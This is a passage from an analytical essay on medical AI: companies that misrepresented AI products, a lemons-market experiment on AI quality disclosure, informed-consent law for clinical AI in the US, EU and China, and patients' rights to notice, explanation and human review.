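| Nate (April 2025) | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder |

Seward & Kissel (2024), a law firm, summarised the third case for its clients without naming Rimar. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that the app's true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

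None of the false claims in these cases concerned whether the AI might injure someone. Presto and Nate were accused of hiding their use of human workers, not of hiding errors. Hidden human labor matters a great deal to an investor, who is paying for a business that can grow without hiring, but a patient might be pleased to learn that a person was secretly checking the software's work.

The case closest to a hospital ward involved claims made to customers, not investors. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' conditions for staff in at least four large Texas hospitals. It advertised a rate of "severe hallucination", meaning seriously wrong inventions, of less than 1 in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without a fine, agreeing to explain how it calculates such figures.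 A hospital comparing products would have struggled to check the rate, because it would need to review several hundred thousand summaries to find more than a handful of severe errors.

### When buyers cannot see the quality

Economists call a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a defective car. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built such a market for AI and recruited 330 people to use it. Each person made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for each correct answer.

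Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, but participants didn't know how many. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score from testing, but a third of the lemons scored high and then did badly in use. With full disclosure, they also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good systems with certainty. The researchers tried full disclosure only when nine of the ten systems were lemons.

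The experiment's settings determine how often someone who delegated would be right:

| Lemons among 10 systems | Picking at random | Picking a high accuracy score | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The researchers assumed from earlier work that people would get about 55 percent right by themselves. With six lemons, an accuracy score makes delegation worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. With nine, three-quarters of high scores still come from lemons, so people would do better alone.

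Without disclosure, participants delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. Seeing accuracy scores didn't change how often participants delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. They earned about 36 more coins per task with three lemons and 24 more with six, when each correct answer was worth 30 coins. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

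Even with full disclosure, people delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. They may have overrated their own judgement, distrusted the AI or preferred to decide for themselves. Only 30 people took part in this version, so the percentage is rough.

These participants were users rather than investors, but what users can see affects what is worth funding. If hospitals can't tell a good sepsis system from a bad one, a company that spends more on safety can't charge more for it, and its investors get a lower return than those who backed the bad system. Accuracy scores help only if they are hard to game. A company whose system scores well on tests but does poorly on real wards would gladly publish the score, and an investor might welcome that.

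The experiment didn't test how sellers or investors would respond, because the researchers simulated the systems and kept the price of using them fixed. Its lemons were also much worse than most real products would be. All three tasks had only two possible answers, so a system that was right 15 percent of the time would have been very useful to anyone who could do the opposite of what it recommended.

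## Must people be told, or asked, before AI is used?

Patients have a legal right to facts that are material to their decisions, but Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that existing consent law mostly doesn't require doctors to disclose their use of AI. She adds that American courts have decided few relevant cases. Legislatures in California, Texas and Europe have added rules, most of which require notifying the patient. Hardly any require the patient's permission.

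### What a doctor must disclose

American states are split roughly evenly between two tests for what a doctor must disclose. Under the physician standard, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. Under the patient standard, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding on treatment. That test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case about a young man who was not told that his back surgery might paralyse him.

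When Cohen applies these tests to AI, neither helps the patient much. The physician standard is nearly circular for a new technology, because if few doctors mention AI, a reasonable doctor needn't mention it either.

The patient standard looks more promising. Researchers could describe a treatment to two groups, mention AI to only one, and see whether fewer people in that group accept it. But the legal standard is based on a reasonable patient, who may differ from the average one. If most people refused a good treatment because they wrongly thought the software was guessing, a judge might decide that a reasonable patient would have accepted it.

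Australian law adds a duty towards the particular patient (Zhang, 2026, *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*). A woman who had told her doctor that she didn't trust software would presumably have a better claim there than in an American state that considers only the reasonable patient.

Cohen concludes that a doctor who relies on an opaque AI system is more like one who recommends aspirin than one who chooses a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know about the Magic 8-Ball. But a doctor who recommends aspirin doesn't tell the patient that she has no idea how it works, because she has good reason to believe that it does. A clinical trial or a regulator's review can give her the same kind of reason to trust an AI system, even if she can't explain its recommendation. On this view, a patient needs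 to be told about the software when that evidence is missing, even if the doctor could explain how the software works.

### Inexperienced surgeons and interested doctors

Courts have sometimes required doctors to disclose facts about themselves as well as about the treatment. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a woman lost the use of her arms and legs after surgery on a brain aneurysm. When she had asked the surgeon about his experience, he said he had operated on comparable aneurysms "dozens" of times. Hers was a more difficult kind, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know how inexperienced he was.

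A patient could make a similar argument about software that lets an ordinary doctor do a specialist's work. The patient might want to know that the doctor is using the software and would be unqualified without it. But most American courts have rejected the reasoning in *Johnson*, because they treat only information about the procedure itself as material. At least one court rejected a consent claim from a patient who had asked about her surgeon's qualifications and received a misleading answer, but it suggested that she might sue for fraud.

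Patients have a somewhat better argument for being told when financial interests are involved. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without mentioning that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or economic interests that may affect their judgement. AI is normally different because a hospital is supposed to use it for the patient's benefit. The two are more alike if the hospital bought the system to save money, particularly if the system recommends cheaper treatments that don't work as well.

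A Utah case suggests that hospitals might have their own duty to obtain consent. A badly injured child needed constant ventilation while staff moved him to another floor for a scan. The hospital had no portable ventilator, so staff borrowed one that a company had brought in for a sales demonstration. It failed on the way, and the child died shortly afterwards. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), the Utah Court of Appeals held that a hospital should obtain consent before authorising unfamiliar equipment. A newly installed AI system could be unfamiliar in the same sense, but few courts have followed the decision.

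Cohen concludes that failing to mention AI usually doesn't breach American consent law. He sees a better case for disclosure in four situations: the patient asks and the doctor misleads her, the AI has an outsized role in the decision, the AI serves a goal that may conflict with her health, or the doctor lacks good reason to think it works. Even then, he isn't confident that a patient would win a lawsuit. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

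A patient who proves that the doctor should have mentioned the AI must also show that the undisclosed risk came about, and that she or a prudent person in her place would have decided differently if told. The man with prostate cancer in Cohen's earlier example agreed to surgery even though he had been told about the risk of incontinence. He would have to persuade a jury that hearing about the AI as well would have changed his mind.

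Nicolas Terry, a law professor at Indiana University, expects the early lawsuits to involve more obvious failures. On *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, a Petrie-Flom Center podcast that Cohen hosts, he mentions experimental systems used without research approval, devices that regulators haven't cleared, and staff who knew about a particular risk or had no training on the machine.

### Is AI just another tool?

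Doctors already use plenty of software without discussing it with patients. An ECG machine records the heart's electrical activity and often prints its own interpretation, which can affect treatment. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, a bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should also seek permission for a particular type of suture, and use a worse one if the patient preferred it. The bioinformatician also worried about the on-call doctor who looks something up at night. Patients are probably safer if that doctor checks, and a duty to announce each search might discourage checking.

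Some patients see no need to be told. A participant in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about either. Another wanted to be told so that he would know AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

The usual reply is that AI differs from older tools in ways that matter. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* lists several. AI systems can be hard to explain, and evidence that they help patients is inconsistent. They typically prompt an action instead of just supplying information, and hospitals almost always give them to clinicians who didn't request them. Patients have also said clearly that they want to know when AI is used.

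This reply is only partly convincing. Agreeing to receive information is easy in a survey, so people may say yes to more of it than they would want in a consultation. An ECG machine also prints its interpretation whether or not the doctor asked for it. The more important difference is whether the doctor can check the result. If the machine reports an irregular rhythm, she can look at the tracing herself, but she can't use a normal tracing to check software's prediction of future atrial fibrillation. Patients could therefore need to be told about the software's prediction but not the machine's interpretation, even when both come from the same recording.

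### Risk and the ability to check

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, link the duty to inform patients to the risk a tool poses and how well a clinician can catch its errors. They cite a survey in which 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and take this as evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew. Discomfort does not meet the legal test, though, because a patient may be uneasy about the software and still accept the treatment.

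The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* warns that telling patients about every AI tool would be impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust.

Kusterbeck, a medical journalist, describes a similar test from the bioethicist Susannah Rose. Rose considers whether the tool makes decisions by itself, whether it would change the patient's care plan, and how much clinical risk it introduces. If the patient's care stays the same, the hospital may not need to tell the patient about the tool. If the tool decides alone or would change the treatment significantly, Rose wants a formal consent process.

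Any such test needs a way to grade risk. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, suggest multiplying three things:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence, which can be at most 1. Suppose a system harms 1 patient in 1,000, and the hospital gives the harm a severity of 50. If the hospital is 90 percent confident in those figures, the risk score is 0.001 × 50 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.056. If it is only 50 percent confident, the score rises to 0.1. A hospital that has studied its system less therefore has to be more careful with it. Allen and colleagues use this score to decide how closely staff should supervise the system and whether it needs research ethics approval. They consider the need for patients' consent separately, at the end.

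A single score can also hide what kind of risk is involved. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, Kiener (2020) argues that doctors should sometimes disclose three risks that even the best AI carries: cyberattacks, systematic bias, and a mismatch between the system's assumptions and the patient's situation. The dialysis patient in Henderson is an example of the last. A warning on admission might not have helped her much, but it could have given her or her family a reason to mention her kidneys again.

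The weakness of this approach is that the hospital assesses its own system. It may classify an alert as low-risk because a nurse can check it, even though its protocol requires her to act on it regardless. Cohen's proposal for changing the law deals with this better. He would favour disclosure whenever hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules restrict the doctor's freedom to disregard the AI, and also when the doctor lacks good reason to believe the AI is right.

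In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello and colleagues also limited their framework to tools that a human oversees, because "use of autonomous AI in health care is rare". Six months later, Utah announced its prescription-renewal chatbot, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors check its actions only at first. Under Rose's test, patients who use it should go through a consent process.

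### Can consent excuse a bad system?

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) object to relying on disclosure when the problem is the quality of the system. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient allows a surgeon to cut her open. But her consent can't make it acceptable for a hospital to use a faulty sepsis alert, because she can't test the alert or fix it. Asking for her consent would shift the hospital's decision onto someone who can't make it properly.

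They distinguish the sepsis alert from a mental health chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment. Talking to a chatbot is a matter of personal preference, and a patient can easily refuse. The sepsis alert is part of how the hospital runs, like its standards for sterile equipment, and usually neither the patient nor her doctor can switch it off. A hospital needs good evidence for both systems before it offers either one or considers which of them patients should be able to choose.

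Cohen sees a stronger case for telling the patient when a doctor has no good reason to think a system works, whereas Spector-Bagdady and London would say that the doctor shouldn't be using it. This is a serious problem for that part of Cohen's account. They seem right about a system that is simply bad. The answer is less clear for a system that works less well for some patients but still better than the alternative.

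Cohen gives the example of software that recommends breast cancer treatment from mammograms but was trained on data from too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ from white women's. Its advice is less accurate for them, but if it still leads to better treatment than a doctor working alone, withdrawing it would harm them. Disclosure has a purpose here because a patient could reasonably weigh the uncertain benefit for herself, as a dying patient does when offered a drug tested only on another type of cancer.

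A hospital that has to tell every patient about an AI system may examine it more carefully before using it, even if patients don't understand the disclosure. Spector-Bagdady and London's argument is compatible with this. They object to disclosure as an excuse for weak evidence, but leave open whether hospitals should disclose a system that works.

### Does routine use imply consent?

Patients haven't necessarily accepted AI just because their hospitals have adopted it. Some people argue that once AI becomes a normal part of care, patients agree to it by coming to the hospital. Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, compares this argument to a burglar announcing that he is in your house to stay and you had better adapt.

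Donahue also doubts that the usual practice is good enough to take for granted. He cites research in which about 65 percent of American hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models, and fewer than half of those hospitals checked the models for bias. The hospitals that can't check are often short of money, so poor and rural patients are more exposed to biased models. He wants patients to know about the AI and be able to opt out.

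The best argument against having to tell or ask patients is that medicine couldn't function without some implied consent. As Cohen explains, a patient who agrees to treatment also agrees to many small parts of it that nobody lists. A Pennsylvania court held that a doctor needed no separate consent to use forceps during a delivery, because they were a tool for carrying out care the patient had already accepted. Cohen also doesn't think patients would have a right to the older method if AI produced better results for everyone, just as they can't insist on an obsolete blood test.

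That argument depends on the AI being better, and Donahue says hospitals often haven't checked whether it is. But under his remedy, a patient who opts out of a biased model may end up with an overworked nurse and no model, and she might be worse off. The hospital would still use the model on everyone else.

### A prediction of death

Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, led a team that built an algorithm to estimate whether a cancer patient would die within six months. It used each patient's recent hospital stays, other illnesses and laboratory results. The team wanted doctors to talk with patients about their wishes for the end of life while there was still time to act on them.

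Christopher Manz, Ravi Parikh and colleagues reported a randomised trial in 2020 in which doctors received a weekly list of up to six patients with appointments who had at least a 10 percent predicted chance of dying within 180 days. The doctors also got a text message on the day of the appointment unless they opted out. The share of high-risk patients' visits that included a conversation about serious illness rose from 3.6 to 15.2 percent.

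Parikh describes no step at which doctors told patients about the algorithm, and the university's ethics board waived individual consent for the trial. Explaining his reasoning to the Petrie-Flom Center, he says that doctors form a prognosis from many uncertain pieces of information and don't normally go through them one by one. He adds that the uncertainty in the algorithm's estimate would be hard to convey. His most important reason is that the estimate doesn't determine whether the conversation takes place, so he advises doctors to treat it like an X-ray or a lab result. He accepts that consent might be necessary if a high score automatically triggered a test.

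The comparison with an X-ray doesn't really support keeping quiet about the algorithm. A patient knows she has had an X-ray, and her doctor usually tells her what it showed. If doctors treated the algorithm's estimate the same way, they would tell patients about it.

The 10 percent threshold is a better reason for caution. If the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten patients at the threshold will be alive after 180 days, so a patient who heard only that a computer had flagged her as likely to die would get the wrong idea. But a doctor could tell her, without giving a number, that a program had identified this as a good time to discuss her wishes. Cynthia Chauhan, a patient advocate with heart failure, said on the same podcast that if she found out afterwards that AI had been used in her care, she would ask why nobody had told her.

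By Cohen's criteria, the doctors probably had no legal duty to tell patients about the algorithm, because they could ignore the list, it led to a conversation, not an operation, and a trial supported the method. But if a patient asked why the doctor was raising the subject that day, an answer that left out the algorithm could mislead her. The hospital also had a financial interest. Parikh says the work came largely from an "operational priority" of the health system, because hospitals tend to overuse resources on cancer patients near the end of life. Many patients would also welcome fewer futile treatments, so their interests and the hospital's may well coincide. Still, a patient might reasonably want to know that a programme meant partly to shift spending had prompted the conversation.

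### The law in late 2026

American consent law leaves most of these questions to doctors and hospitals. Lawmakers have filled some of the gaps with rules specific to AI or automated decisions:

| Rule | When it applies | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (since January 2025) | Generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical matters | Yes, unless a licensed clinician reviews it | No | No | No |
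| California SB 1120 (since January 2025) | A health insurer decides whether care is medically necessary | No | No | Yes | No |
| Texas SB 1188 (since September 2025) | A clinician uses AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Yes | No | Yes, of records the AI creates | No |
| Texas HB 149 (since January 2026) | A provider uses AI in health care | Yes, if necessary after an emergency | No | No | No |
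| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles (since May 2018) | An automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request | Sometimes |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 (since October 2025) | AI is used in a patient's care | Yes | No | Yes, a doctor decides | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (since August 2026) | A person interacts directly with an AI system | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | AI helps make decisions in listed areas, including emergency triage | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes | No |

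California's AB 3030 requires notice only for AI-generated messages to patients, so a hospital could run a sepsis alert without telling anyone. The hospital also doesn't have to give notice if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who approves a chatbot's draft after a quick glance may satisfy this exemption. SB 1120 applies to insurers and requires a qualified human, rather than software, to make any decision to refuse treatment.

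Texas goes further in SB 1188, which requires a doctor who uses AI to help with a diagnosis to tell the patient, whether or not the doctor checks the result. HB 149 appears broader, but it takes its notice requirement from a rule about people who are "interacting" with AI. A patient whose records pass through a risk model in the background isn't obviously interacting with it, so lawyers could disagree about whether the patient must be told. Neither law gives patients a right to refuse the AI.

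The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring consent. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises, and for explicit consent. If the decision relies on health data, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Software that chose a patient's treatment by itself would probably need the patient's explicit consent or such a law.

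The word "solely" seems to exempt most hospitals, since a doctor nearly always signs the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the lending decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital risk score that staff follow by protocol, although a court might give more weight to a doctor's examination than to a bank clerk's signature.

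An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. For a patient, that could mean learning that a lower heart rate would have kept her off the list.

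Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical issues, contrasts this rule with the Italian law, which requires doctors to inform patients whenever AI is used in their care. Both laws would cover a chatbot that phones a patient, but only the Italian one would cover a program that reads her scan.

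The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. From December 2, 2027, organisations that use AI in listed areas must tell people that they are subject to it, assign trained staff to oversee it, and explain its role in a significant decision if the person affected asks. The list includes systems that rank emergency calls or triage emergency patients. The 2024 Act put most diagnostic software in a separate group, for products that already need safety certification. The duties to inform and explain don't cover that group, so European patients will have a clearer right to know about AI used to triage them in an emergency than about AI used to diagnose them.

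### China's proposed grades

China's Civil Code requires doctors to explain a patient's condition and treatment, and to obtain explicit consent for surgery and for special examinations or treatments. Courts can enforce this even when the treatment was competent. In one case that Zhang describes, a patient's eyelid drooped in 1999 after surgeons removed a fatty lump. The court found the hospital at fault because it hadn't warned of the particular muscle injury behind the drooping, and the patient had lost the chance to decide.

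The Code has no separate grades for AI. Zhang, a legal scholar at Tianjin University, proposes four, based on how much the AI decides and how far it changes the relationship between doctor and patient:

| Grade | Example | What the doctor must tell the patient | Who mainly bears responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that transcribes medical notes | Nothing beyond the usual explanation | The doctor |
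| Advisor | A program that analyses brain scans for signs of stroke | That AI was involved, and why the doctor followed or rejected it | The doctor for the decision, the developer for defects |
| Collaborative | An intensive care system that recommends drugs, which a pump delivers once a doctor confirms | How the doctor and AI decide together, and what is uncertain | The patient for the final choice, if properly informed |
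| Autonomous | A surgical robot that works alone on defined tasks | That AI will act alone, with specific authorisation beforehand | The patient if the AI stays within the authorisation, the developer if it doesn't |

Under the proposal, unlike most rules now in force, a doctor would need the patient's specific permission before letting an autonomous system act, the patient could always refuse, and the doctor would have to be able to stop the system at any time. The requirements for the advisor grade would also have obliged the doctors of Parikh's patients to mention the algorithm and explain why they followed it.

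But under Zhang's scheme, a patient who authorised a surgical robot after a proper explanation would bear primary responsibility for harm it caused within its authorised task, while the developer would be liable only in proportion to its fault. By contrast, a patient who agrees to surgery accepts its known risks but can normally still sue if the surgeon is careless. Zhang's scheme is close to what Spector-Bagdady and London warn against, because the patient, unlike the developer, can't inspect the robot's software.

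## What would informed consent to an AI decision require?

People who join medical studies of AI ought to be better informed than most patients, because researchers normally have to explain a study in writing before anyone agrees to take part. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 114 of these consent documents, which they found in June 2025 on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical studies. The studies covered 32 medical fields, most often cancer and heart disease.

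In 66 of the documents (58 percent), the researchers did not disclose what type of AI they were using or what it was for. Twenty-one documents (18 percent) mentioned no risks, and another 42 said there were no additional risks. Only three mentioned operational or technical risks.

Many of the researchers had already written the missing information down in the public register. Only 30 percent of register entries left out the AI method, compared with 58 percent of consent documents. The 58 percent is a little hard to interpret, though, because it combines the type of AI with its purpose. A patient needs to know that software will read her scan, but not that it is a "convolutional neural network", a common kind of image-reading software.

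Su and colleagues also checked whether the documents were short and readable. They allowed 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes of reading, and a grade below 13 on the SMOG index, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

SMOG grade = 1.0430 × √(30 × long words ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

Long words have three or more syllables. A grade of 13, the start of college, means about three long words per sentence, and "artificial intelligence" is two of them. Only 16 documents (14 percent) passed both tests. Thirteen included a picture or diagram, and just one of those explained what the AI did.

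Consent documents are hard to read whether or not AI is involved. According to *Unveiling readability challenges*, 5,239 consent forms for trials of all kinds averaged about 14 pages, and most exceeded the eighth-grade reading level that ethics boards recommend. Staff may have explained more in person than the AI consent documents did, and Su and colleagues did not test what any participant understood. Still, someone had to ask these participants for consent, while patients in ordinary care often get no document at all.

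### What patients want to know

Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) held online written discussions with 42 American patients in late 2022 for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*. The patients read about four tools, including one that estimates the risk of sepsis after surgery. They wanted to know how accurate a tool was, what its limits were, whether a doctor checked its results, who made it, who would see their data and what it would cost them.

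Thirty-three of the 42 participants thought AI software needed a label, though some worried that people would misread it, as they do nutrition labels. They disagreed about consent. One "could not care less" whether anyone asked for their consent, some thought a single broad permission would be enough, and others wanted to be asked every time. Nearly half of the participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so most patients might ask for less, or for different things.

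Consent doesn't require everything in this list. The maker's name helped some participants judge reliability, but error rates would be a better guide. The list also leaves out things a patient would need to know, such as what happens after an update.

### Who has the last word

Patients need to know what happens after the software gives its answer. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, suggest that doctors start with one sentence: "An AI system will assist your clinician; a human remains responsible for your care." It is short and reassuring, but a hospital could use it both for a risk score that doctors mostly ignore and for the sepsis alert in Henderson, which led straight to an order. A patient there would have learned more from "If the alarm goes off, staff will start fluids unless a doctor stops them."

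In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) propose that buyers of a diagnostic system find out whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. The disclosure should also include the answer and describe what staff do in practice, since a nurse who faces discipline for overriding an alarm is not very free to override it.

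### Errors beside human errors

An error rate isn't much use to a patient unless she can compare it with the alternative. In the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 20 are deteriorating, and the system finds 18 of them. Suppose a clinician working without it finds 16 and raises 49 false alarms.

| Invented example | Clinician | System |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients found | 16 | 18 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 4 | 2 |
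| False alarms | 49 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 25% | 16% |

The system finds 2 more patients and raises 49 more false alarms, or about 25 extra false alarms for each extra patient found. Whole numbers like these are harder to slant than relative figures, since the vendor could truthfully advertise that the system halves missed cases and a critic could truthfully reply that it doubles false alarms.

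"Two more" is a net figure. The clinician and the system must find at least 14 of the same patients, because there are only 20 to find. If they agree on exactly 14, the system catches four patients the clinician would have missed and misses two the clinician would have caught. Those two would be worse off if the hospital replaced the clinician with the system. If the hospital used both, it would find between 18 and 20 patients and raise between 98 and 147 false alarms. A patient therefore needs to know whether the software replaces a human check or adds to it.

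An AI tool that identifies patients who need care does not necessarily help them recover, and most hospitals could not tell a patient whether theirs does. Of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay (2026). For the others, a hospital making an honest disclosure would have to tell patients that it does not know whether the device helps people recover.

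### People like me

One participant in Stroud and colleagues' study wanted to know, before trusting a result, "that people like me have been represented in the tests". In an example from Li and colleagues, a doctor might respond by explaining that a system is 97 percent accurate overall but may be less reliable for patients over 75. This is better than giving only the average, but "may be less reliable" could mean 95 percent accuracy or 60 percent.

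Often nobody has a better number. Suppose the invented hospital's system found three of the four dialysis patients who deteriorated during testing. That is 75 percent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The hospital would need roughly 35 dialysis patients who deteriorated to estimate a rate of around 90 percent to within 10 points. If 2 percent of dialysis patients deteriorate, it would have to monitor about 1,750 of them.

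Few hospitals could do that for every group, but they can at least tell dialysis patients that the testing included too few people like them. That is a good reason for these patients to prefer a nurse to the AI, or to ask for both.

### What nobody can explain

*A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities* argues that patients can't follow the logic behind an AI system's treatment plan, which makes their informed consent "a formality". *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against requiring an explanation. One argument against is that consent has always been about a treatment's risks and benefits, never its mechanism, which is also the point of Cohen's comparison with aspirin. Arguments in favor are that an explanation shows respect and can help a patient accept an upsetting diagnosis.

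The reply seems right about agreeing to a system in advance. A patient who knows that it finds 18 of 20 and raises 98 false alarms can decide whether she wants it to monitor her, even if nobody can trace its calculations. The missing explanation matters later, when the system raises an alarm about her. If the nurse can tell her that her pulse set off the alarm, she can answer that she has just walked back from the bathroom. Without a reason, neither of them can catch that mistake. So she should learn before she agrees that staff may be unable to explain an alarm.

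Treatment recommendations are harder, because software can recommend the wrong treatment for a patient without making an error. Cohen's patient with prostate cancer might accept a somewhat shorter life to avoid incontinence. If the software ranks treatments only by survival, it will still recommend surgery to him, and its error rate won't reveal the problem. Its developers know what goal they trained it for, even if they can't explain how it reaches a particular answer. He can make an informed choice without that explanation, as long as the developers disclose the goal and his doctor can set out the alternatives.

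Hospitals can also buy software that is easier to explain. Li and colleagues would choose an interpretable model whenever its AUC is within 0.01 or 0.02 of a more complex model's. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so the hospital would lose at most one or two correct rankings per hundred such pairs. Explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are less dependable. Li and colleagues warn that heat maps, which highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced the result, can change with noise in the image.

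### Updates and responsibility

A patient agrees to a particular version of a system, and the company may replace it while she is still in hospital. Li and colleagues propose including the model's name and version in the record of her consent. Su and colleagues propose a checklist for AI studies in which researchers would promise to tell participants about significant changes. Neither paper defines which changes are significant.

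One workable rule is to tell patients when an update changes something the hospital told them. For example, the stricter alarm setting described at the beginning would cut the invented system's results to 16 patients found and 49 false alarms. These match the clinician's results, so the patient would lose the only advantage they had agreed to. A new rule that staff must start treatment after every alarm would matter even more, though the software would be the same. Patients wouldn't need to be told about a security fix that didn't affect the results.

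The hospital can keep this promise only if it continues to count the cases the system finds and misses. Even then, a system that finds 90 percent of cases on average will find 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13 percent of the time by chance, so a small hospital might need a year or more of records to know that an update had made the system worse.

Li and colleagues describe responsibility for harm as currently "ill-defined" and propose dividing it. Developers would answer for the software's reliability, hospitals for testing and monitoring it, and clinicians for patient care, though clinicians would not be solely responsible for errors that come from an opaque model. A hospital can't settle the law in a consent form, but it can say whether it accepts responsibility and whom to call. One of Stroud and colleagues' participants wanted to be told about AI mainly to know whom to contact if something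 went wrong. Fifteen of the 114 documents in Su and colleagues' sample listed no emergency contact.

### A usable way to refuse

In Tanzania, software called CAD4TB reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in places without a radiologist. Brown and Yamoah describe it as one of three cases in sub-Saharan Africa where a system's output can take effect without human review. The others are screening for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that collect symptoms by phone and advise people whether to seek care. For some Ghanaians, these chatbots may be the main form of triage.

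The tuberculosis software does fairly well. In an early Tanzanian study it had an AUC of 0.84. But according to Brown and Yamoah, patients don't learn that a computer read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human reading. They therefore propose three rules for such systems:

- Patients hear, in plain words and their own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they can ask for human review.
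- Every system has a way for a patient or clinician to get that review before anything happens.
- Explanations suit the person receiving them.

They argue that a sentence from a health worker or a symbol on a phone screen would be better than a long form that patients can't use. They call the rules hypotheses and present no data from patients. Instead, they infer what patients know from how the programmes work.

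The right to review matters most for people the software clears. A positive result leads to further tests, which may expose a mistake, but someone with a negative result goes home, perhaps with tuberculosis. She has no reason to ask for a second reading if she doesn't know that a computer did the first, so she needs to hear about the software before she gets the result.

It is also unclear who would do the second reading, since the software's main attraction is that it works without radiologists. If the nearest radiologist reads the clinic's images once a week, a patient who refuses the software may wait seven days for an answer while she infects her family. That risk calls into question whether she is free to refuse.

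A clinic that has never had a radiologist isn't pressuring patients when it tells them a human reading takes a week. The shortage limits their options, but nobody is using it to control their choice. A hospital that dismissed its radiologists after buying the software, however, created the delay itself. If it also sends patients who refuse the AI to the back of the queue, it is punishing them. Li and colleagues want patients to have a human-only route "without penalty", and a reasonable test would be whether that route is at least as fast as it was before the software arrived.

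Letting patients refuse the AI and see a radiologist instead costs money. If every clinic needed a radiologist on call, some would offer no screening, and their patients would be worse off than under the arrangement Brown and Yamoah criticise. One radiologist could probably cover many clinics remotely if few patients refused, but nobody seems to know how many would.

Patients on an ordinary hospital ward sometimes can't refuse an AI system. For example, they usually can't have the sepsis alert that Spector-Bagdady and London discuss switched off. A hospital may still be right to use a system that patients can't refuse, but it is giving them notice and shouldn't call that consent.

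### A disclosure in about 100 words

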